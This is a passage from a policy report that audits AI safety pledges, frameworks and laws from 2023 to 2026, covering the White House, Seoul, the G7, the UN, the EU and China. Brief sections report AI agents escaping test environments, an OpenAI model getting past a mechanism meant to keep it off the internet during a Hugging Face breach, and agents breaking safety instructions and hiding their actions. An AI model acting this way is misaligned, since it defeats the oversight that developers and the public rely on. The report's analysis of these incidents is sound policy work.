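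OpenAI's other major promise was its Preparedness Framework, which it published as a test version on 18 December 2023. Staff would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and acting autonomously. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or below.

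The company revised the framework in April 2025. It reduced the levels to two, high and critical, and stopped tracking persuasion, which it said it would handle through its usage rules. It also required safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it releases a model with high capability. In practice this is close to the old rule, which also judged models with their safeguards in place.

The biggest change was a new clause about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and still be more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit the damage, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. The 2023 framework had no such exception for competition, so the revised version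 counts as diluted.

OpenAI and Anthropic both weakened their strictest promises with competitors in mind. OpenAI made an exception in advance for cases where a competitor behaves worse. Ten months later, Anthropic went further and dropped the unconditional promise.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, six companies made a new set of promises at the White House, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

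In the months before the meeting, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a poll from the month of the meeting in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of checks:

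1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including hacking and biological and chemical risks, and keep it from breaking into other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses the controls
4. an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them

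In 2023, companies promised to let outside experts help test their models, but assigned nobody to check whether they kept their promises. The accord improves on this by calling for an auditor who examines the company's controls as well as its models, and for directors responsible for following up.

The White House accord also has fewer signatories. Five of its six companies had signed in 2023, and the sixth, xAI, is new. Amazon and Microsoft, which develop their own models and scored 67% and 73% in the study, did not sign, and neither did most of the September 2023 group. The companies appoint the auditors themselves, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. The auditors report to a board committee, whereas the 2023 commitments asked companies to publish safety findings on major new models.

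Neither document has a penalty for companies that ignore it or a government body to enforce it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. He told reporters he was considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, but the board is not part of the agreement. The accord does say that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the agreement only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

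Like the 2023 commitments, the accord partly describes what companies were doing anyway. Deutscher notes that the six already had several of the practices in place, and that these do not always work. An OpenAI model involved in a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, for example, had got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. The accord can therefore add most through its outside auditors and board committees. It will be hard to tell whether companies use these properly unless they publish the auditors' findings.

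The accord adds a new promise on top of the commitments of 2023, which no one has cancelled. Mahoney and Thelen call this kind of change layering.

### Were the promises empty?

The case against the companies' promises is that the two clearest ones of 2023, Anthropic's promise to pause and OpenAI's promise of computing power, did not last. The average company could also show evidence for only about half of the White House commitments it had signed. In May 2026, the White House was considering government oversight of testing before release. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called this "a recognition that Big Tech cannot self-regulate", in a statement published by Hardin (2026) in *White House working group on AI*.

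Critics add that such promises can do harm. Wang and colleagues point out that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. Legislators who believe the company is acting may then see less need for a law.

Defenders of voluntary promises never claimed that the promises would be enough. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* strongly supported the commitments and expressed hope that they would lead to binding rules. To some extent they did. In May 2024, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to write safety frameworks much like Anthropic's. GovAI describes such frameworks as a foundation for frontier AI laws in California, New York and the EU. A law is easier to write when companies have already tried out what it requires, and it is harder for them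 to call a rule impossible after following it for two years.

This defense works well for some promises and badly for others. The practices that spread were mainly testing, documenting and reporting, which cost a company fairly little. Reports on what a model can do also help to sell it, which may be why all 16 companies published them. But a company that keeps a promise to stop, or to give up scarce computing power, may fall behind one that doesn't. Anthropic gave that reason when it withdrew its promise.

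Voluntary promises are thus a reasonable way to learn what good practice looks like, but a poor way to ensure that a company holds back a dangerous model when a rival is close behind. Only a rule that also binds the rival removes that problem. Anthropic makes a similar point in its 2026 policy, where it suggests that third parties should decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the argument is good enough.

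This report counts the White House commitments as kept at all three dates because the text still stands and companies visibly follow parts of it. That rating applies to the promise itself, not to how fully companies complied. Compliance was uneven at the end of 2024, and there has been no comparable check since.

| Promise | End of January 2025 | End of 2025 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
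| White House commitments | Kept, compliance uneven | Kept, compliance unknown | Kept, compliance unknown |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Kept | Kept, with looser details | Diluted |
| Its promise to pause regardless of rivals | Kept | Kept | Revoked; a conditional promise is a weaker functional successor |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Kept | Diluted | Diluted, no later change known |
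| OpenAI's pledge of computing power | Left unimplemented | Left unimplemented | Left unimplemented |

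## Checking the pledges made at summits, in the G7 and at the UN

Governments also made promises to one another in 2023. A government that lost interest could stop mentioning its promises without having to cancel anything, so an audit has to look at what governments later signed and produced.

The Bletchley summit produced four pledges to check: shared language on severe risk, a plan to test new models, a commissioned scientific report, and a promise to meet again.

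### What governments were willing to write about risk

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, through either deliberate misuse or models that don't do what people intend. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. New Zealand joined in October 2024, so the declaration still had some appeal almost a year later.

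At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU were more specific. Their statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes two abilities that could make a model a severe risk. One is giving meaningful help to a group that wants chemical or biological weapons. The other is evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. China, Brazil and Ireland had all signed at Bletchley but are not among the 27 countries.

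The ministers also planned to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. That summit ended without any agreed thresholds.

The emphasis shifted away from safety at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The summit's final statement was mainly about making AI inclusive and sustainable. It commended the earlier summits for their work on safety but did not mention catastrophic harm. About 60 countries and organizations signed, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the statement did too little to address national security.

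Both governments endorsed the text from the New Delhi summit a year later, which committed them to even less. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. One sentence seems to be based on the 2023 Bletchley declaration, in which governments called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks and of ways to address them. In 2026 they wrote that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important".

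| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | What it contains on severe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Weapons, evasion of human oversight, and a plan for thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organizations, including China but not the US or UK | Praise for earlier safety work, no mention of catastrophe |
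| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries and two organizations, including the US, UK and China | Nothing on severe risk; security "remains important" |

The number of signatories may be part of the reason. A text that Iran, Israel, Russia and Ukraine will all endorse is likely to be bland, and many of the newer participants care more about getting access to AI than about the dangers of models built elsewhere. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the United States and China both accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley. The hosts' priorities and the change of president in Washington probably mattered too. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted that the New Delhi text had no concrete commitments.

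No government has withdrawn from the Bletchley Declaration, but governments have not used it as an agreed description of the danger since the Paris summit. This pledge therefore counts as diluted.

### The promise to meet again

In the Bletchley text, governments looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and they kept that promise in Seoul. They also mentioned "future international AI Safety Summits". The result there is mixed, since the meetings have continued but no later one has had "safety" in its name. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, counts New Delhi as the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South.

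The fifth summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and one of its two priorities is "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The word "safe" was missing in New Delhi. The United Arab Emirates is set to host in 2028, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. The gap between summits has grown from under seven months to sixteen, which is not unusual in diplomacy but is long given how quickly AI changes.

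The summits continued but moved away from safety, which is conversion in Mahoney and Thelen's sense. Because the summits still take place, governments could use the one in Geneva to bring back some of the focus on safety.

### The plan to test new models

Governments accepted an "increasing role" in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after release, according to the second-day statement at Bletchley, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). They planned to invest in public testing "depending on their circumstances", and to share results with the countries where a model would be deployed if they could do so safely. The UK government's press release presented this as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging their models' safety. That fairly describes the ambition, but the statement did not oblige anyone to hand over a model.

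Four large developers agreed around the summit to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the British institute pre-release access. Access improved later that year, when the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1.

The statement also asked governments to oversee testing of models developed "within their countries". Most of the signatories had no domestic frontier developer in 2023, so the pledge depended heavily on the United States and, because of Google DeepMind, on Britain. Both still test unreleased models, so the pledge counts as kept. Nobody outside government can check how often they share the results with the other signatories.

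### The scientific report

The Bletchley governments also agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on what frontier AI can do and how dangerous it is, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Britain chose Yoshua Bengio to lead it. The planned single report became a series in Seoul, where ministers welcomed an interim version and resolved to support further ones.

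The first full edition, by then called the International AI Safety Report, came out in late January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. It reviewed research on AI's abilities, risks and safeguards, and made no policy recommendations. Two shorter updates followed in autumn 2025, because a yearly report goes out of date quickly in this field. A second full edition came out in February 2026, just before the New Delhi summit.

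This pledge has delivered more than its makers promised. It also kept risk under discussion while diplomats were dropping the subject. The text that governments endorsed in New Delhi did not contain the word "risk", though they had a new report in front of them with hundreds of references on it. It is much harder to establish whether any government changed a policy because of the report, and the report's survival is not evidence that anyone acted on it.

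### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies, including Samsung, the French developer Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, made their own commitments at Seoul. The text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit. The framework would set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would keep its models below them and what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

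Eight months before Biden left office, the companies also repeated the eight White House commitments of 2023, almost item by item. Two more governments witnessed these promises, and seven of the companies had not signed in Washington.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) found four companies with a framework in September 2024. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) counted twelve by May 2025, so the deadline seems to have worked. The number then stopped rising. More companies had joined the pledge, bringing the total to 20, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that November that eight of the 20 had still not published one, including all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

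The Midas Project (2025), an advocacy group that monitors AI companies, applied a stricter test just after the deadline, checking whether each of the original 16 companies had fulfilled every part of the promise. It concluded that ten had not, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI. It gave six companies an F, and no company scored higher than Anthropic's B-.

The frameworks themselves are thin. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, and nuclear engineers have had decades to develop theirs. The companies' own best practices are a better comparison. A company that matched the best of its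 peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

In the Seoul text, the companies promised to set thresholds clear enough to tell whether a model had crossed them. But in the study, all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The companies also promised to explain publicly any change in their approach, but Stelling and colleagues found that some had weakened their commitments without clear justification.

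### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation of a broken Seoul promise concerns Google. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 but did not publish a model card, the document that reports a model's abilities and safety tests, until about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. They objected to the delay and to how little the company had disclosed about outside testing. Google had described the first release as experimental and said it was honoring its commitments.

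The text partly supports both sides. Companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to report publicly on its capabilities and limitations, but only the assessment has a deadline. Google could therefore run its tests on time, publish the results late and still comply with the wording. The companies also promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in testing, so a company that involves no outsiders still has to say so.

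The critics have the better argument about the purpose of safety reports. A report helps people decide whether to use or allow a model, and it can't do that if it appears weeks after millions of people have started using the model. Labelling a release experimental does little to prevent misuse. Still, Google delayed publishing, and nobody showed that it had skipped the tests. A publication deadline in the Seoul text would have settled the dispute.

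### The G7 code and its reports

The G7's Hiroshima code at first had no way to tell who followed it. In March 2024 the G7 asked the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, to find one. The OECD launched a public questionnaire on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names 13 companies that had promised to fill it in, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

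The first batch covered 19 organizations, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and the round ended with 25 reports. All 13 companies appear to have kept their pledge, although Amazon's report came out six months after the April deadline.

The OECD simplified the form in May 2026 to attract smaller organizations and separated the questions for companies that build models from those for companies that use them. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organizations had pledged to complete the new version. By the end of November, its table listed 35 reports for the year.

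| | 2025 round | 2026 round, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 25 | 35 |
| Organizations that also reported in the other round | 16 | 16 |
| Large American developers | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and apparently Google |
| Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer | None | None |

The total rose by 40%, but most of the growth came from organizations that the code was not originally about. The 2026 reports include one from the Paris transport operator RATP and one from a Korean preparatory school, which had also reported in 2025. Such organizations may learn something from reporting, but their reports contain little information about frontier risks. The number of large American developers that reported fell by one, because Amazon had not reported by the end of November, although it had pledged to report again.

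In the second round, only about 20 of the roughly 55 organizations on the OECD's list of pledges had reported by late November. Some of the others may still report, since the OECD accepts reports at any time, but the cut-off for its next analysis was 1 September.

The OECD also warns that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what organizations submit. The code counts as kept, and companies visibly use the scheme, but their reports are weak evidence of compliance because they are self-descriptions.

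### From a UN advisory body to a UN panel

The UN Secretary-General set up an advisory body on AI in October 2023, a week before Bletchley. It led to more than most of the ten measures, though it is not counted among them because its task was to give advice. Minkara (2026), of the UN's information center in Washington, writes that the body spent nearly a year looking for gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that these discussions needed a common scientific basis. The body recommended a scientific panel.

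The UN General Assembly created a standing panel on AI in August 2025, along with a yearly meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 it had to appoint the panel's 40 members, which is normally a formality. The United States demanded a recorded vote and called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the UN's account of the meeting, the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. The American government endorsed the New Delhi declaration that same month, so it was evidently objecting to a standing body that would publish findings it could not control, rather than to every international text on AI.

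The panel has worked quickly, publishing a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and presenting it in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue, which drew people from more than 170 countries (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026). Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, and the next dialogue is in New York in May 2027. Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, also co-chairs the UN panel. In the UN's announcement of the preliminary report (2026), he warned that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm.

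In September the panel issued a short study of how AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached Hugging Face that summer. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarizes the study. The experts blamed neglect of basic cybersecurity first, but they were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not find the uncertainty about it reassuring.

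In 2024, ministers in Seoul described nearly the same danger when they listed models that evade human oversight through deception or by getting around safeguards. By the time something like it happened, the summits no longer covered the subject, and a panel of scientists had to raise it again.

The panel covers only non-military AI, and it may inform governments but not tell them what to do. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a longer-term danger. Scientific bodies of this kind need governments' acceptance but also independence from them, and Oweke argues that they decline if they lose that balance. The panel is less than a year old, so its ability to keep that balance has hardly been tested.

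### Do recurring products last longer?

| Pledge | End of January 2025 | End of 2025 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared language on severe risk | Kept | Diluted | Diluted |
| Testing statement | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Scientific report | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Promise to meet again | Completed | Completed; later summits renamed and less about safety | Completed; Geneva planned for 2027 |
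| Governments' thresholds (Seoul) | Not yet due | Left unimplemented | Left unimplemented |
| Companies' frameworks (Seoul) | Not yet due | Kept by 12 of 20 | No later count known |
| G7 code | Kept, no reports yet | Kept, 25 reports | Kept, 35 more reports |
| UN advisory body | Completed | Completed; panel created | Completed; panel at work |

Pledges that led to recurring work, such as a report, a questionnaire or a meeting, have mostly lasted, while those that only expressed a view or an intention have mostly faded. This is to be expected because recurring work gives particular people a task and a deadline, and outsiders notice if it isn't done. Nobody notices when governments stop intending to "promote consistent approaches". Experts can also write a new edition of a report without asking every government to approve each sentence, whereas a summit declaration needs new agreement from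 whoever is in office that year.

In the Seoul pledges, governments and companies both promised to define thresholds before the French summit. Each company was responsible for its own document, and twelve wrote one. No one in particular was responsible for the governments' thresholds, which never appeared. This suggests that a deadline helps only if a particular person or organization would be embarrassed to miss it.

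Some cases don't fit this pattern. The testing statement was almost entirely a statement of intent, yet it has survived because two institutes with staff and budgets were doing the work. The summits still take place regularly but no longer serve their original purpose. The American center's public reports on leading models looked like a recurring product until the administration reportedly halted them. Whether a publication lasts may depend on who can stop its publisher. The administration could stop the American center on its own, but when it opposed the UN panel, it lost by 115 votes. If so, the International AI Safety Report is less secure than it looks, because the British institute hosts its secretariat.

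There is also a risk of hindsight, because some of the routines began after the pledges were made. The scientific report was a one-off until Seoul, and the G7 code had no reporting scheme for its first fifteen months. Governments may have built routines around the pledges they already cared about, which would make the routines a sign of support rather than the reason the pledges lasted. Eight pledges are too few to show which came first, especially as several involve the same governments and even the same scientist.

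A less flattering explanation is that these products last because they impose so little on governments. A report can't delay a model's release, and a company that answers the OECD's questionnaire gives up only some staff time. The American vote against the UN panel shows that a government may object even to a report, but none of the surviving pledges has forced a government or a company to do something it strongly wanted to avoid.

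## Checking the laws negotiated in the same months

Unlike a summit pledge, a law can force a company to do something it strongly wants to avoid. In 2023 politicians and officials in Brussels, Beijing, Ottawa and Washington were working on binding rules for advanced AI. Those in Brussels and Beijing finished their rules. The plans in Ottawa and Washington failed, although two American states later passed laws with some of the same content.

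### How the EU came to regulate models

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI by how it was used, so a company that sold software for screening job applicants would have had many duties, but the developer of the language model inside the software would have had almost none.

ChatGPT made this gap hard to ignore, though a few negotiators had noticed it earlier. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out. Its text already covered general-purpose AI but left the duties to a later decision. The European Parliament settled its position in June 2023, after ChatGPT had been spreading for half a year, and wrote duties for the developers of such models directly into its draft of the law.

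Those duties were nearly dropped. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France had a young company, Mistral AI, that it hoped would compete with the Americans, and Germany had the same hope for Aleph Alpha. The December compromise put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on the most powerful. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) confirms that the Council and Parliament added the chapter on these models to the original proposal.

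The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with its later changes marked. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, explain the model to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from some of this. If a model poses what the Act calls "systemic risk", its developer must also:

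- test it, including by deliberately attacking it
- assess and reduce the risks it could cause across the EU
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and tampering

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took nearly four times the European threshold but well below the American one, so the EU was regulating models that already existed.

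A lower threshold is also more likely to become outdated as models grow. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the Act's threshold. To correct for this, the Act lets developers argue that a model is harmless despite its size, and lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months.

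### When the duties began, and who signed the code

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, examine a model, order its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) said the change made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

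The Act states the duties only in general terms, so independent experts wrote a code of practice explaining how to meet them, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security; the last applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs the safety chapter must write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and normally let outside experts evaluate its models. Companies made similar promises in Seoul, but keeping them is now a way to comply with the Act.

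About two dozen companies signed the code at the start, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. No large Chinese developer was on the first list. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Like any company that refuses, Meta must still meet the Act's duties, but has to show in some other way that it does.

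Signing the code doesn't guarantee that a company won't be prosecuted either. As the European Parliament points out, only formal technical standards create a legal presumption that a company complies, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write standards for general-purpose models. Companies will probably have to rely on the code for some years.

By early December the Commission had been able to issue fines for only four months. European regulators usually take years over large cases, so we could conclude very little from a lack of fines at this point.

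### What the digital omnibus delayed

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in the rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed postponing the high-risk rules in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a bill that makes many changes at once. The Commission wanted the new start dates to depend on when technical standards were ready, up to a final deadline. The Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which companies and regulators can plan around.

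The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started.

| Part of the AI Act | Entered the text in | Start date as adopted | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2021 | February 2025 | Unchanged, with two new bans from December 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI ("AI literacy") | 2023 | February 2025 | Weaker duty |
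| Duties for general-purpose models | 2023 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-made content | 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2021 | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk products, such as medical devices | 2021 | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The official reason for the delay was that the standards weren't ready, and this was true. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of the standards in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Many national governments had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

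High-risk systems that are on the market before the rules start do not have to comply unless their makers significantly change the design. The European Union also clarified that companies can keep selling new units of these systems. Hiring and credit software released during the sixteen-month delay may therefore never have to meet the rules. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

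Some of the other changes narrow the Act permanently. Software in a regulated product now counts as a safety component only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce a danger, which excludes features that just add convenience or efficiency. Machinery moves almost entirely under its own safety law, although the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into that law by August 2028. Employers must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

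The omnibus also strengthened parts of the Act. It banned AI systems that make images of child sexual abuse, or sexual images of real people without their consent. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, now also supervises most products that developers build on their own models. The office can inspect premises, question staff and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. Lawmakers added that the Commission should give the office enough permanent experts for this work, which suggests they weren't sure it would.

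People disagree about how much the omnibus mattered. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argued that Brussels had only given itself more time. But the delay has a practical effect, because unchecked systems could reject job applicants in 2027. The omnibus also rolled back the literacy duty, which had applied since February 2025, although *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, maintains that nothing already in force was rolled back.

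Under the audit's rules, the high-risk provisions count as diluted because legislators postponed and narrowed them, while the general-purpose duties count as kept. The Act as a whole counts as diluted because the high-risk rules make up much of it. The omnibus fits Mahoney and Thelen's prediction that a rule protected by strong vetoes will change through layering, because lawmakers left the structure in place and added delays, exemptions and a few new duties.

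The part of the Act that negotiators added after ChatGPT survived intact, while the part that was delayed longest was already more than a year and a half old when ChatGPT came out. This counts against the view that policies fail because politicians make them in a hurry, but the two parts also differ in other ways. The general-purpose duties fall on a few dozen large developers, who had a finished code to follow. The high-risk rules would have reached thousands of ordinary businesses, many of them small, that had been waiting for standards. Not all of the 2023 additions did well either, since the literacy duty, which was later weakened, also dates from that year.

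### China's interim measures

Chinese regulators had binding rules for generative AI in force almost a year before the EU's AI law, although the European Commission's *AI Act* presents that law as the first legal framework for AI anywhere.

China's regulators removed some of the harshest parts of their April 2023 draft before issuing the final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services that July. The draft would have required companies to guarantee that AI-made content was true and accurate. The final rules require them to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempt research and systems that companies don't offer to the public.

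The most important provision covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice means most public chatbots. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. A company applies through the regulator's provincial office, which passes the application to the national office. The application includes the security assessment, details of the training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

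A technical document from February 2024 explains what a company should show. It needs at least 2,000 test questions and 10,000 keywords. In the tests, the model has to:

- give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of questions
- refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse
- refuse no more than 5% of the ordinary questions

The last requirement stops developers from passing by building a model that refuses everything. Most risks on the official list concern content, such as attacks on the political system, discrimination or false advertising. The document mentions self-replication and biological weapons only as longer-term risks to watch.

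Officially this is filing, not licensing, but a company must complete it before it can legally offer its chatbot to the public. No other large country has come as close to requiring permission before release. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and more than 600 by November 2025. A company that builds an app on a model someone else has already filed only has to register the app with the provincial office.

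These numbers show that the rules are in use, not that the models are safe.

Officials have since built on the measures. In a campaign in spring 2025, regulators took action against more than 3,500 AI products, including some that had skipped the filing. Rules in force since September 2025 require both visible labels and hidden data on AI-made text, images, audio and video. Three national standards on generative AI security, one of them based on the 2024 document, followed that November. In December, regulators published draft rules for AI companions that imitate people.

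China still has no general AI law. The State Council included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. The interim measures are more than three years old and count as kept.

### The laws that never came

**Canada.** The Canadian government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, as part of a larger privacy bill. The act covered "high-impact" systems but left that term to be defined in later regulations. After ChatGPT's release, the government tried to fix the act. In autumn 2023, the industry minister proposed a list of high-impact uses and new duties for general-purpose systems. That September, companies also began signing a voluntary code meant to apply until the law was ready.

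The amendments made the bill more concrete but also gave a parliamentary committee far more to debate. The committee was still working on it on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed its unfinished bills, including this one. The next government's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that Canada would put less weight on regulation and would not simply bring the old act back. The act counts as left unimplemented at all three dates.

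The United Kingdom's Conservative government, which hosted the Bletchley summit, did not want a new AI law. But Chris Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced a short bill in November 2023 to create an AI regulator. It passed the Lords in May 2024 and lapsed two weeks later, when the prime minister called an election.

Labour won that election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The king's speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's plans, repeated the aim but did not list a bill. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate the next year to make companies' testing agreements binding. Ministers then repeatedly postponed the bill, reportedly in part to stay close to the Trump administration, and widened it to cover the dispute over AI and copyright. They are not known to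 have introduced it. The promise came after the surprise window but concerned the testing agreed at Bletchley, which is still voluntary, so it counts as left unimplemented.

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the country should create an agency to license the most capable AI models, with the power to revoke licenses. In September, two members of that subcommittee, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a plan for such an agency.

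The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues instead invited the entire Senate to a series of private forums with executives, researchers and critics. The guests at the first included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates (DRG News, 2024). Schumer asked everyone in the room whether the government should have a role in overseeing AI, and reported that they all raised their hands. The question was easy to agree on because it didn't specify what the government should do.

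The group spent almost a year on its recommendations and published them in May 2024. It called for at least $32 billion a year in public spending on AI research outside defense. It left regulation to the Senate's committees and did not propose a licensing agency. None of the committees' main AI safety bills had become law when that Congress ended in January 2025, so the licensing proposals count as unimplemented.

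The idea returned in 2026. In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would make government testing mandatory for the most advanced models (Curi, 2026, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*). By mid-September, senators were negotiating a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). This power would do much of what Altman had asked a licensing agency to do in 2023.

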